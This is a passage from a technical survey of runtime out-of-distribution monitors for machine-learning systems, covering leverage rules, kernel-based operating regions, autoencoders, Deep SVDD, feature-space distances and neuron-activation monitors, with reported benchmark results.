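where x̄ is the training average. For the alcohols, the number of carbon atoms can stand in for molecular weight, since the two rise in step. The average is 4.4, the sum of squares is 17.2 and the warning value is 3 × 2/5 = 1.2.

| Alcohol | Carbon atoms | Leverage | Range box | Leverage rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
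| Methanol | 1 | 0.87 | outside | inside |
| Pentanol | 5 | 0.22 | inside | inside |
| Octanol | 8 | 0.95 | outside | inside |
| Nonanol | 9 | 1.43 | outside | outside |

The leverage rule accepts methanol and octanol, which the range box excludes. The OECD guidance gives a larger example, in which a model predicts toxicity to the fathead minnow. The model uses one descriptor, how readily a chemical dissolves in fat rather than water. With 86 training chemicals, the warning value is 6/86, or 0.07, which a chemical reaches when its descriptor is about 2.2 standard deviations from the training average. Six of the training chemicals and two of the eight test chemicals exceeded this value.

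Leverage is directly related to accuracy, unlike most envelope scores. If the true relationship is linear and the measurement errors are independent with variance σ², the variance of the model's fitted value at x is σ²h, where h is the leverage at x. High leverage therefore means the training data determine the prediction poorly.

The rule has two weaknesses as an envelope. Like a single enclosing sphere, it gives its lowest score to the centre of the data, even if no training data lie there. Its false-alarm rate also varies with the number of descriptors. With a large training set and descriptors that follow a bell curve, it rejects about 2.5% of familiar chemicals with one descriptor, 1.8% with two and 0.04% with ten.

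A chemical can have low leverage and still differ from the training set in a way that no descriptor records. Simple esters, for example, have a narcotic effect on aquatic life. Adding a halogen atom next to the ester's carbonyl group makes the molecule react with large biological molecules and drastically increases its toxicity. Its weight and solubility might still be typical of the simple esters used to fit a model. Some programs therefore also split each molecule into fragments and issue a warning if the training set lacked one of them.

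Modellers still use these simple rules, often together. For instance, *Development of a QSAR model for predicting PPARα activation by PFAS*, a paper on a family of fluorinated chemicals, combines a range box with the leverage rule.

### A region built from recorded states

An operational design domain (ODD) is also a region in measured variables, but engineers usually write it by hand early in a project. The range of a single variable may be obvious, but limits that depend on several variables, such as an aircraft's landing speed in given weather and visibility, are much harder to state in advance. Christensen and colleagues propose recovering the domain from recorded operating data instead.

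Their method treats each recorded state xᵢ as an anchor and places a Gaussian kernel on it:

αᵢ(x) = exp(−½ Σₖ (xₖ − xᵢₖ)² / vᵢₖ)

The sum runs over the variables, and vᵢₖ is the squared width of anchor i's kernel along variable k. The method then combines all the kernels into one affinity:

α(x) = 1 − Πᵢ (1 − αᵢ(x))

If each αᵢ were the probability of an independent event, α would be the probability that at least one of them happened, so the affinity never exceeds 1. For example, two anchors that each contribute 0.5 give an affinity of 0.75, and a third raises it to 0.875. The monitor accepts an input if its affinity reaches a threshold, which the designer sets from held-out records to meet the false-alarm budget.

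With this combination, the affinity at every anchor is 1 because the anchor's own kernel is 1 there. Every anchor is therefore inside the region whatever the threshold, even if it is an isolated record. A density estimate, by contrast, gives an isolated record a low value and may leave it outside.

Small contributions can also add up. A thousand anchors that each contribute only 0.001 give an affinity of 0.63. The kernels must therefore become narrower as records accumulate, or the region will spread outwards. The method sets their widths from the distances between neighbouring anchors. Let m be the median distance from an anchor to its nearest neighbour, and dᵢₖ the gap between anchor i and its nearest neighbour along variable k. Apart from a tiny lower limit that prevents numerical problems,

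vᵢₖ = (s × m)² × exp(−dᵢₖ / m), with s = √(ln N)

where N is the number of anchors. With 1,000 anchors, s is 2.63. An anchor whose neighbour is almost at the same value of a variable gets a kernel about 2.6m wide along it. The width falls to 1.6m if the gap is m, and to 0.2m if the gap is 5m. Adaptive density estimates usually do the opposite and widen the kernels in sparse areas to smooth the result. Christensen and colleagues narrow them so that an isolated record has little influence on the region around it.

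In a test with two variables, they compared this rule with fixed widths, using an affinity cutoff of 0.5. As they added anchors, the furthest accepted point went from 1.0 to 3.4 units outside the true boundary with fixed widths, but fell to 0.1 units outside with the width rule. They also prove that the volume where the fitted and true regions disagree tends to zero under this rule. The proof assumes at least two variables and anchors drawn independently and evenly from the true region, but points in operating logs are seldom drawn this way.

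Logs also contain many near-identical records, for example from an aircraft in steady cruise. These reduce m, which distorts every kernel. In one test, duplicates lowered the fitted region's overlap with the region fitted to clean data to 0.685, measured as shared area divided by combined area. Merging records that differed by less than the sensor's resolution raised the overlap to 0.936.

The kernels are aligned with the axes and cannot tilt, which is a drawback for a method meant to capture relationships between variables. With 1,000 anchors and a narrow band of valid states, the learned region's overlap with the true region was 0.916 when the band lay along an axis, but fell to 0.808 at a slope of 1 and 0.744 at a slope of 3.

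### Shrinking kernels near known outside points

If the designer has examples of conditions that should be outside the region, the method can use them to correct it. It takes the outside example with the highest affinity, finds the kernel that contributes most to that affinity, and multiplies the kernel's squared widths by a fixed factor below 1. It repeats this until every outside example has an affinity below a chosen limit, such as 0.01.

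With a factor of ½, each step doubles the exponent in the kernel, which squares the kernel's contribution. A contribution of 0.5 falls to 0.25, then 0.06, then 0.004. The procedure always ends because no outside example coincides with an anchor, so each kernel needs only finitely many reductions.

A kernel shrinks in every direction, so familiar inputs on its far side also lose affinity. In 72 synthetic tests, the correction excluded at most 5% of the held-out familiar points that the region had previously accepted. The guarantee covers only the examples supplied, so the region may still contain an unsafe condition that nobody recorded or labelled.

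### The aircraft collision-avoidance test

Christensen and colleagues tested the method on two experimental systems that tell an aircraft how to avoid another. The vertical system advises climbing or descending based on four variables: the difference in altitude, the aircraft's own vertical speed, the time until the two are closest, and the previous advice. The horizontal system advises turning left or right based on seven variables, including the other aircraft's distance, bearing and speed. The researchers had 622,110 recorded states for the vertical system and 385,925 for the horizontal one. Each system already had a specified ODD, so they could compare the fitted region with it.

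The evaluation used a million test points for each system. Half were spread evenly over ranges slightly wider than the ODD, and half were small displacements from recorded states. Precision is the share of accepted points that are in the ODD, and recall is the share of points in the ODD that the region accepts.

| System | Points in the ODD | Precision | Recall at the lowest threshold | Recall at a 10% false-alarm budget |
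|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical | 78.9% | above 0.99 | 0.633 | 0.592 |
| Horizontal | 73.8% | above 0.99 | 0.655 | 0.461 |

Recall is low mainly because the recorded states don't cover large parts of the ODD. Even at a threshold close to zero, the regions miss more than a third of the test points inside the ODD. Raising the threshold to meet the false-alarm budget lowers recall by another 4 percentage points for the vertical system and 19 for the horizontal one. These figures are compatible with a 10% budget because the budget limits false alarms on inputs distributed like the records, while recall here also counts conditions that the records lack.

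High precision is easier to achieve here because both ODDs are plain boxes with no limits on combinations of variables. If all the records are inside such a box, a box fitted to the range of each variable would also be inside it and have perfect precision. The test therefore shows that the kernel region rarely extends beyond the permitted ranges, but not that the method can recover a complicated ODD.

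A second experiment with the vertical system is more informative about the regions' shape. The researchers removed all 62,192 records in which the aircraft were within 300 feet of each other vertically and no more than eight seconds from their closest approach, leaving a gap in the data. They then checked how often each region wrongly accepted held-out points from the gap.

| Region | Points wrongly accepted |
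|---|---|
| Convex hull | 54.7% |
| Kernel region | 4.2% |
| Kernel region, corrected with outside points | 0.55% |

The hull fills in much of the gap, while the kernel region mostly avoids it, even though it was built without examples from the gap. For the corrected version, the researchers built the region from 20,000 anchors and supplied the removed records as outside examples. The procedure took 4,389 steps but changed only 235 kernels. The outside examples covered this gap thoroughly, so the 0.55% figure does not show how well the method would exclude a danger represented by only a handful of examples.

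Storing every record may be unnecessary. With only 5,000 randomly chosen anchors for the vertical system, precision at the lowest threshold was still 0.998 and recall was unchanged at about 0.63. Fewer anchors make the runtime check faster, because an exact check evaluates every kernel. Using only the nearest kernels is also faster, but it always lowers the affinity, so it can cause additional false alarms. In a separate test with 600,000 anchors, keeping the nearest 512 roughly halved the computing time and changed 3.2% of decisions.

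Even with measured variables, the designer has to decide which inputs count as close. Bearings of 179° and −179° are two degrees apart, but the horizontal system's kernels treat them as almost a full circle apart. The kernels also treat differences between the numerical codes for the previous advice as distances, so advice coded 1 counts as closer to advice coded 2 than to advice coded 4.

### Sparse data in five dimensions

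The width rule worked much less well on an artificial region with five variables and 1,000 anchors, or only about four values along each axis. At an affinity cutoff of 0.5, the overlap with the true region was at most 0.029 under the default rule but reached 0.591 with s fixed at 1.

The default kernels are too wide for this many dimensions. A disc with a radius of 2.63 has about 7 times the area of one with a radius of 1, but in five dimensions the ratio of volumes is about 126. Far more anchors therefore contribute at each point, and their small contributions add up even at points well outside the true boundary. At the 0.5 cutoff, the region accepted 86% of the test points that should have been outside it.

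The affinity still ranked the points fairly well. Its area under the precision–recall curve was 0.856, third among the seven methods compared. Much of the failure therefore came from the fixed cutoff. When Christensen and colleagues set the threshold from held-out familiar points, false alarms stayed close to the allowed rate. The monitor then excluded between 93.6% and 99.8% of outside points across this region and two regions with two variables each.

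They also tried reducing s by the square root of the number of variables. This raised the overlap at the 0.5 cutoff to between 0.217 and 0.289, still well below what a smaller fixed s achieved. They leave open how s should depend on the number of variables. They chose s by comparing overlaps with a known true region, so a designer without one could not choose it the same way.

### Unsafe states in the records

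The region shows where a system has operated, whether or not it was safe there. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that it includes unsafe conditions that appear in the data and excludes valid conditions that don't. For example, in a tenth of the vertical system's recorded states, the two aircraft were within 300 feet vertically and eight seconds or less from their closest approach. Those states fell outside the region in the second experiment only because the researchers had removed them from the data. In a region built from all the records, each of those states used as an anchor has an affinity of 1.

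The familiar inputs in the tests also came from the same sources as the anchors. The tests did not cover mislabeled records or operating conditions that change after the data are collected.

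## Choosing the features in which the region is drawn

The aircraft systems take a handful of input variables, each of which an engineer can name. A camera frame consists of thousands or millions of pixel values, none of which means much alone, so the designer has to turn them into features before fitting a region.

### Distances between raw pixels

The simplest option is to treat each frame as a point with one coordinate per pixel. Distances between such points are a poor guide to what the frames show. For example, a grey-scale frame of 100 by 100 pixels might have values from 0 for black to 1 for white. Its upper half shows a distant fence as alternating black and white columns, each one pixel wide, and its lower half shows an even grey road.

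If the camera turns by one pixel, the black and white columns swap. All 5,000 pixels in the upper half change by 1, so the new frame is √5,000, or about 71, away from the old one. If a dog walks onto the road instead, it might cover 200 pixels and differ from the grey by 0.5 in each, which moves the frame by only √(200 × 0.25), or about 7. A sphere around the original frame wide enough to contain the harmlessly shifted frame also contains the frame with the dog.

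Good features change a lot when the frame changes in a way that matters to the model, and little otherwise. For braking, the colour of a traffic light matters but the colour of the car in front does not. Such features are hard to choose because the designer has to decide which differences to discard before knowing what unfamiliar inputs will arrive.

### Autoencoders and reconstruction error

An autoencoder learns features from the training inputs without any labels. It consists of two networks. The encoder compresses an input x into a shorter list of numbers, the latent representation, and the decoder rebuilds the input from that list. Training minimises the reconstruction error, the average squared difference between the d numbers in the input and those in its rebuilt version x̂:

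E(x) = (1/d) Σⱼ (xⱼ − x̂ⱼ)²

The monitor can use the network's reconstruction error as its score. Compression is meant to force the network to rely on regularities in the training data, so its reconstruction of an input without them should be distorted.

The degree of compression is hard to choose. Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2018) explain in *Deep One-Class Classification* that an autoencoder with no compression can copy any input perfectly, familiar or not, while one with total compression can at best return the average training input every time.

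Even with a well-chosen degree of compression, an autoencoder can accurately reconstruct inputs that are far from the training data. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) gives a simple example. Suppose every training input is a pair of equal numbers, such as (1, 1) or (2, 2). The encoder can store the average of the two numbers, and the decoder can output that average twice. The slightly uneven pair (1, 1.2) then comes back as (1.1, 1.1), with an error of 0.01. The pair (100, 100) comes back exactly, with an error of zero, although it is far from all the training data.

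The same happens in any linear autoencoder. When trained optimally, it projects each input x onto a flat surface through the data. The reconstruction is x̂ = VVᵀx, where the columns of V are perpendicular unit vectors, so VᵀV is the identity matrix. Any point on the surface has the form a = Vc, and its reconstruction is VVᵀVc = Vc = a, so the error is zero however large c is.

ReLU networks can behave the same way because they become linear far from the data. This linearity also causes the excessive confidence that Hein and colleagues studied. Sigmoid units mostly avoid this problem because their output levels off, but Bouman and Heskes found that a sigmoid autoencoder trained on two clusters could reconstruct points between them too well.

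They also trained an autoencoder on images of the handwritten digits 4, 5 and 7, using a latent representation of two numbers. They decoded points from across the latent plane into images and measured how well the autoencoder rebuilt each one. One image that resembled none of the three digits had an error of 0.014, while the lowest error on any training digit was 8.47. Because they searched for such images deliberately, the experiment shows that such images exist but doesn't measure how often a camera would produce one. Whether the problem occurred depended on the choice of digits and the random starting weights, and sometimes changed from one pass through the training data to the next. A designer with only familiar inputs cannot tell from their errors whether a particular autoencoder has this problem.

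Another weakness of reconstruction error is that it weights all pixels equally, so a small region that decides the model's answer may contribute almost nothing to the total. Cai, Ozdagli and colleagues, in *Inductive Conformal Out-of-distribution Detection based on Adversarial Autoencoders*, tried multiplying each pixel's error by that pixel's influence on the predicted class. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a random unfamiliar input scores higher than a random familiar one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

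When the familiar inputs were black-and-white handwritten digits, plain reconstruction error scored at least 0.998 against coloured digits and photographed house numbers. It scored lower in three tests with unknown classes, at 0.943, 0.840 and 0.692. The version with unequal weighting scored slightly lower still in those three tests, at 0.940, 0.829 and 0.683.

### Distance in a variational autoencoder's latent space

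The pair (100, 100) escapes the reconstruction error, but its latent value of 100 is far from the training values, which lie between 1 and 2. A monitor could therefore measure how unusual the latent representation is. A variational autoencoder is convenient for this because training also shapes the latent space. For each latent number j, the encoder outputs a mean μⱼ and a standard deviation σⱼ, and training penalises their distance from a standard bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

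D(x) = ½ Σⱼ (μⱼ² + σⱼ² − ln σⱼ² − 1)

A latent number with mean 0 and standard deviation σⱼ = 1 adds nothing to the score, while one with mean 3 and the same standard deviation adds 4.5. Familiar inputs also score above zero, because the encoder needs a small σⱼ to record a detail precisely, and a σⱼ of 0.1 adds 1.8 even if the mean is 0. The designer therefore has to set the threshold from the scores of familiar inputs.

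In *Interpretable Detection of Distribution Shifts in Learning Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, Yang, Kaur and colleagues list several earlier vehicle monitors that used this divergence, including one that applied it to short sequences of frames. They point out that variational autoencoders often need careful manual tuning and that the monitor is only as good as the tuned autoencoder.

Latent distance can also miss unfamiliar inputs, because the encoder maps many different inputs to the same latent values. In the example of equal pairs, (11.5, −8.5) has an average of 1.5, which is in the middle of the training range. But its reconstruction is (1.5, 1.5), which gives an error of 100, so a monitor that also checks reconstruction error would flag it. Checking both is therefore better than checking either alone, though it can still fail. Bouman and Heskes trained an autoencoder on the digits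 0 and 1 and found an image mixing features of both that lay where the two classes meet in the latent space. Its reconstruction error was 0.022, while the training digits had errors of at least 1.61.

### Deep SVDD

Autoencoders learn to rebuild inputs, and the monitor then uses them for another purpose. Deep SVDD, the method that Ruff and colleagues introduced, trains a network directly for drawing a small region. Ordinary SVDD encloses the data in a sphere after a fixed mapping. In the deep version, the mapping is a neural network φ(x; W), and training adjusts its weights W so that the sphere can be small. One version minimises

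R² + (1/νn) Σᵢ max{0, ‖φ(xᵢ; W) − c‖² − R²} + (λ/2) Σₗ ‖Wₗ‖²

The first two terms are the SVDD objective with C = 1/(νn), and ν again limits the share of training inputs outside the sphere. The last term keeps the weights of each layer l small. If the designer trusts that almost all the training data are normal, a simpler version leaves out the radius and pulls every input towards the centre:

(1/n) Σᵢ ‖φ(xᵢ; W) − c‖² + (λ/2) Σₗ ‖Wₗ‖²

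Both versions score a new input by its squared distance from the centre, ‖φ(x; W) − c‖². The monitor has to store only the network, the centre and a threshold, whatever the size of the training set.

Apart from the small penalty on the weights, these objectives have a perfect but useless solution. If the network returns c for every input, all the distances are zero and the sphere shrinks to a point. Every unfamiliar input then scores zero too. Ruff and colleagues call this hypersphere collapse and give three design rules to prevent it:

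- **Fix the centre before training.** If training can move c, it can set all the weights to zero and place c at whatever the network then outputs. The fixed centre must also differ from that all-zero network's output. Ruff and colleagues use the network's average output on training data before this stage of training starts.
- **Leave out bias terms.** A bias is a constant that a layer adds to its weighted inputs. If the weights are zero, the layer's output depends only on the bias, and training can choose the bias so that the final output is c.
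- **Avoid activation functions that level off at a nonzero value.** A sigmoid unit's output approaches 1 as its input grows. If some feature is positive for all the training inputs, a large weight on it pushes the output close to 1 every time, and this constant can replace the missing bias.

A ReLU network without biases doubles its output when its input doubles, so it cannot return the same nonzero output c for every input. But preventing this constant output does not guarantee useful features. The training objective includes no unfamiliar inputs, so the network may discard a property that would distinguish them from familiar ones.

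Ruff and colleagues tested Deep SVDD by training on one class of image at a time and treating the other nine classes as unfamiliar. On handwritten digits, the simpler version averaged an AUROC of 0.948, a one-class SVM 0.913 and an autoencoder 0.897. On the small photographs of CIFAR-10, Deep SVDD and the one-class SVM both averaged 0.648, and the autoencoder 0.594. The SVM used pixels compressed by principal component analysis. Ruff and colleagues chose its kernel width using a small sample of the test data, which gave it some advantage.

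Simple features can compete when the familiar images share an overall layout. A kernel density estimate on compressed pixels beat Deep SVDD for deer, frogs and trucks. Ruff and colleagues observe that the deer and frog pictures have similar colours throughout, and that most truck pictures show street below and sky above.

### Stored prototypes

Yang and colleagues keep the images but replace the pixel distance with a modified form of the structural similarity index, which compares two images window by window on brightness, contrast and the correlation between their pixel patterns. The monitor stores a few typical training frames, called memories, and estimates the density of familiar data around each new frame.

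The method picks a training frame at random as a memory and sets aside every frame within a distance d of it. It repeats this with the remaining frames until none are left. It then tries replacing memories with other frames and keeps a replacement if it reduces the total distance from the training frames to their nearest memories.

At runtime, the monitor finds the k memories mⱼ nearest to the new frame x and calculates

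f(x) = Σⱼ wⱼ K(D(x, mⱼ))

Here D is the image distance and K is a kernel that falls to zero beyond a set distance. The weight wⱼ is larger for memories that represent many training frames. The monitor marks the frame as unfamiliar if f(x) is too low, and raises an alarm once it has marked enough of the most recent frames. Because D satisfies the triangle inequality, the monitor can use stored distances between memories to rule out some memories without comparing them with the new frame.

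Yang and colleagues tested this in CARLA, a driving simulator, on a car with an emergency braking system. In the familiar runs, the obstacle was another car, and it was daylight with slight rain at most. The method reduced 4,488 training frames to 145 memories, or to 36 with a larger d. The table gives results for an alarm that goes off when at least five of the last ten frames are marked.

| Test | Number of runs | Errors with 145 memories | Errors with 36 memories |
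|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar runs | 26 | 0 false alarms | 1 false alarm |
| Heavy rain | 74 | 2 missed | 0 missed |
| Night | 27 | 0 missed | 0 missed |
| Fog | 27 | 0 missed | 0 missed |
| Bicycle as obstacle | 27 | 0 missed | 2 missed |

The bicycle runs matter most because the car crashed in every one of them. Its distance-estimating network had learned only from cars. With 145 memories, the monitor gave an alarm before each of the 27 crashes. It took about 20 milliseconds per frame, less than the 50 milliseconds between frames. An engineer can also find the memory closest to a rejected frame and highlight the pixels that differ most. In one example, those pixels marked the cyclist.

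These results are probably somewhat optimistic, because Yang and colleagues chose the settings by experiment and reported some of the best. Even with no false alarms in 26 runs, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 11% at 95% confidence.

The second test used an autonomous racing car that steered by LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. The steering networks had trained in simulation, where walls never reflected the beams away from the sensor. On the real track, a reflective wall could look like an open path. The monitor built its memories from simulated scans and then checked recordings of real runs. With one of the best settings, it predicted 82% of the crashes, on average about ten time steps ahead, in runs of roughly 70 steps. No crash followed 23% of its predictions. The weaker result is unsurprising because the monitor detects scans that differ from the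 simulation, and the car can sometimes handle those.

### Distances in a trained network's features

A designer can also take features from a network already trained on images. Each layer turns the image into a list of numbers, and the monitor can use the list from a late layer, written z = φ(x). The network stays frozen, meaning its weights do not change while the region is fitted.

The Mahalanobis distance then measures how far z lies from the average training features μ, allowing for their spread:

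S(z) = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

Σ is the covariance matrix of the training features, usually with a small constant added to its diagonal so that it can be inverted. Suppose two features each have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) are the same straight-line distance from the mean, but their scores are 4.2 and 80 because the second departs from the features' usual relationship. Chemists' leverage is the same measure on another scale, and without the added constant it equals (1 + S)/n for n training inputs.

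A threshold on S gives a single ellipsoid, which suits separate clusters badly. If the training data have class labels, the designer can calculate an average μ_c for each class and use the distance to the nearest one:

S(z) = min over c of (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

Here Σ describes the spread of the features around each class's average. The region becomes a set of ellipsoids with the same shape and different centres.

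The nearest-neighbour score makes no assumption about shape. In the version by Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, the monitor first rescales each list of features to length 1, so that only its direction counts. It then measures the distance to the k-th closest training input:

z = φ(x)/‖φ(x)‖ and r_k(z) = ‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖

*Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) uses this score and sets the threshold from the reference data. With 1,000 reference inputs and an allowed false-alarm rate of 5%, the threshold is the 950th smallest of those inputs' own k-th-neighbour distances.

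Sun and colleagues compared the two scores on the same network, trained on CIFAR-10. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the class-based Mahalanobis score missed 38% of unfamiliar images on average over five collections, and the nearest-neighbour score missed 29%. Mahalanobis did better on house numbers, missing 9% compared with 28% for nearest neighbours, but worse on pictures of places, missing 84% compared with 48%.

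Changing how the network was trained helped more. When Sun and colleagues used a training method that pulls images of the same class together in the feature space, the average miss rate of the nearest-neighbour score fell from 29% to 11%. The miss rate was still 39% for CIFAR-100, the collection that closely resembles CIFAR-10.

### Feature collapse

Training a network for one task does nothing to preserve information that the task doesn't need. The network may therefore map an unfamiliar input to the same features as a familiar one, which is called feature collapse. Suppose the car's network distinguishes "vehicle ahead" from "clear road" by detecting wheels, number plates and tail lights. A cow has none of these, so a frame with a cow on the road may get nearly the same features as a frame of empty road, and no choice of region or threshold can then separate the two.

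A layer with fewer outputs than inputs always loses some information. A linear layer that turns 1,000 numbers into 10 leaves at least 990 independent directions in which the input can change without changing the output. Feature collapse happens when an important difference between inputs lies in one of those directions. A network with feature collapse can still tell its training classes apart perfectly, unlike one with the hypersphere collapse in Deep SVDD, which gives the same output for all inputs.

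Valentin (2022), in *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications*, treats feature collapse as a runtime risk separate from out-of-distribution detection. Valentin proposes a test in which the designer withholds part of the training data, trains the network on the rest and checks that the withheld inputs do not collapse. For example, the car's makers could leave out all frames with lorries and check whether the trained network gives lorries features of their own. Passing would be evidence that the network can distinguish lorries from the inputs it was trained on, but not that it can do the same for cows.

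Valentin also examines bi-Lipschitz constraints, which limit how much a network may shrink or stretch distances:

L₁‖x − y‖ ≤ ‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖ ≤ L₂‖x − y‖

The lower limit prevents two different inputs from getting the same features. But if ‖x − y‖ is a distance in pixel space, the constraint brings back the original problem. In the example with the fence and the dog, the minimum change it requires in the features is ten times larger for the harmless shift than for the dog. The lower limit also cannot hold for every pair of inputs if the network has fewer features than pixels.

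A test on driving scenes shows how poorly a monitor can perform when it uses the task network's own features. In *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025) applied the nearest-neighbour score to the features of a network trained to label each pixel of urban driving images from the Cityscapes dataset. The AUROC was 0.68 for real objects lying on the road, 0.57 for dense artificial fog, 0.49 for artificially inserted objects and 0.42 for artificial rain. Feature collapse would explain these results, but the test did not measure it directly.

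### Large pretrained vision encoders

One way around the problem is to take the features from a separate network with much broader training. Keser and colleagues tested four families of such networks, using only the image part of each. CLIP learned to match images with captions, DINO and DINOv2 learned from images without labels, and Grounding DINO learned to find objects that match a text description.

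The monitor fitted its region to the features of the Cityscapes training images. The table shows the share of unfamiliar images that the monitor missed at a false-alarm rate of 5%. For all four encoders, it estimated density with a normalising flow, an invertible network that transforms the features to follow a standard bell curve, whose density is easy to calculate.

| Encoder | Real objects on the road | Inserted objects | Light artificial fog | Dense artificial fog | Real rain |
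|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (RN50x64) | 37% | 43% | 67% | 21% | 22% |
| DINO (ViT-B/8) | 59% | 65% | 52% | 9% | 58% |
| DINOv2 (ViT-G/14) | 46% | 69% | 83% | 54% | 58% |
| Grounding DINO (SwinB) | 16% | 2% | 36% | 0% | 35% |

Grounding DINO was best in four of the five tests, but missed about a third of the images with light fog and real rain. DINOv2 missed more than half of the images with dense fog, possibly because its training encourages similar features for altered versions of the same picture, such as blurred or recoloured ones. That helps with recognising objects but makes fog harder to detect.

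Broad training worked better than training only on the familiar scenes. Keser and colleagues also trained autoencoders on Cityscapes and fitted regions to their latent representations. Across all sizes and density methods, these regions missed 56% to 94% of the images with real objects on the road and 81% to 90% of those with artificial rain.

The method for drawing the region mattered too. With Grounding DINO's features, the flow missed 2% of the inserted objects, a Gaussian mixture missed 58%, and a one-class SVM missed 85%. The encoder processed about 16 full-size images a second on a data-centre graphics processor, so a monitor for a camera with 30 frames a second would have to skip frames or shrink them.

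Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, found that the choice of method matters less as the encoder grows. They used frozen features from three sizes of DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2. The next table gives the AUROC of the plain Mahalanobis distance, computed with one average, one covariance matrix and no class labels.

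| Familiar images | Unfamiliar images | Small encoder | Medium encoder | Large encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.997 | 0.990 | 0.983 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.864 | 0.923 | 0.970 |
| ImageNet-200 | SSB-hard | 0.714 | 0.795 | 0.865 |
| ImageNet-200 | NINCO | 0.700 | 0.800 | 0.908 |

ImageNet-200 contains photographs from 200 classes, and SSB-hard and NINCO are collections meant to be hard to tell apart from it. Larger encoders helped a lot with these similar inputs, but not with house numbers, which even the small encoder separated almost perfectly. Barkley and colleagues also tested a more elaborate score, based on the slope and curvature of the estimated density around each input. On ImageNet-200, the average gap between this score and the simpler one shrank from 0.093 with the small encoder to 0.005 with the large one.

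A single ellipsoid may therefore be sufficient for a large enough encoder, but Keser and colleagues' results are a reason not to assume this for every encoder or task. They used older encoders on crowded street scenes, in which one new object changes only a small part of the picture.

Even with an AUROC of 0.865, a monitor misses many unfamiliar images at a low false-alarm rate. If the scores of familiar and unfamiliar images followed bell curves of equal width, it would miss about 53% of the unfamiliar images at a 5% false-alarm rate. With an AUROC of 0.970, it would miss about 16%.

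With a separate encoder, the monitor can raise an unnecessary alarm over a difference that the car's own network would have ignored. The encoder can also give similar features to two frames that the car's network treats very differently.

### Hand-made and learned features in physics models

Designers can also combine hand-made features with learned ones. PhysicsNeMo, NVIDIA's toolkit for training neural networks on physical problems such as the airflow around a car, includes one guard that uses hand-made features and another that uses learned ones. NVIDIA's *Guardrails* describes both guards as experimental.

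The hand-made guard checks a three-dimensional shape before the model runs. It reduces the shape to 22 descriptors, including the position of its centre, its extent in each direction, its moments of inertia and its surface area. It fits a bell curve, or a mixture of several, to the descriptors of the training shapes. In NVIDIA's example, the guard warns if a new shape is more unusual than 99% of the training shapes and rejects it if it is more unusual than 99.9% of them.

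The descriptors are designed to change when the shape moves, turns or grows. This is useful for the guard because a model trained on shapes in one position and at one scale may fail at other positions or scales, even though a car's position and size in the file would be irrelevant to recognising it.

The learned guard works inside the model, and so far only one of the toolkit's models supports it. It has two parts, both of which issue warnings without stopping the model. The first records the lowest and highest training values of each feature that the model computes from global settings, such as air speed and density, and warns if a new value falls outside that range. The second compares the model's internal summary of the shape with summaries stored from training. By default, it warns if the average distance to the ten nearest stored summaries exceeds 1.5 times the 99th percentile of the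 same distance among the training shapes.

NVIDIA recommends the learned guard where it is available because it should be more sensitive to subtle changes in shape. It also suggests running both guards, since the hand-made one would catch a broken mesh or the wrong class of vehicle. The documentation gives no miss rates for either guard, but they probably fail on different inputs. Two car bodies can have almost the same 22 descriptors and still differ in a small detail that changes the airflow, such as the edge of a spoiler. The learned features may record that detail because predicting the flow depends on it. But training can also cause feature collapse in the learned features, whereas it has no effect on the hand-made descriptors.

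## Boxes around a network's internal activations

A line of research that began in 2018 builds entire envelopes from records of a network's neuron activations. These records are as simple as the training ranges in NVIDIA's learned guard. The envelopes take little space and are quick to check, and an engineer can see which neurons caused an alarm.

### Stored on/off patterns

A ReLU neuron is on when its weighted input is positive and off otherwise. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, keep only this on/off state. They run the training images through the trained network and record which neurons are on in a layer near the output. They store a separate set of patterns for each class, using only images that the network classified correctly. At runtime, the monitor checks whether the new input's pattern is in the set for the predicted class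 and raises an alarm if it isn't.

A layer of 40 neurons has about a trillion possible patterns, so familiar inputs often produce a pattern that no training image produced. The monitor therefore also accepts any pattern within Hamming distance γ of a stored one. The Hamming distance is the number of neurons on which two patterns differ, and the designer chooses γ. If γ = 1 and the pattern 001 is stored, the monitor also accepts 101, 011 and 000. With 40 neurons and γ = 2, each stored pattern has 820 others within range.

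The table shows how γ affected a network that misclassified 1.19% of new handwritten digits. The last column follows from the other figures.

| γ | Images that raised an alarm | Alarms where the network was wrong | Network's errors that raised an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.66% | 10.7% | 69% |
| 1 | 2.01% | 21.9% | 37% |
| 2 | 0.60% | 31.7% | 16% |

A larger γ makes each alarm a better sign of a mistake, but the monitor then misses most mistakes. All these digits came from the same source as the training data, so the results do not show how well the monitor detects unfamiliar inputs.

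Cheng and colleagues store the patterns in a binary decision diagram, a compact graph that tests one neuron at a time. A look-up takes at most one step per neuron, but the diagrams become impractical beyond about 200 neurons. For wider layers, the monitor checks only the neurons with the most influence on the predicted class. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* (Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan, 2023) describes a later version that replaces the diagram with plain arrays, which a graphics processor can compare in parallel.

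On/off patterns also discard how strongly a neuron responded. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (2020) uses several bits per neuron to record which interval its value fell in. The Hamming distance between these codes doesn't reliably reflect how far apart the values are. If four intervals are coded 00, 01, 10 and 11 in order, the first and third differ in one bit, while the neighbouring second and third differ in two.

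### A box for each cluster

*Outside the Box* (Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, 2019) instead records each neuron's lowest and highest value. These limits form a box with one dimension per neuron. Storing a box for d neurons takes 2d numbers, however many training inputs it encloses.

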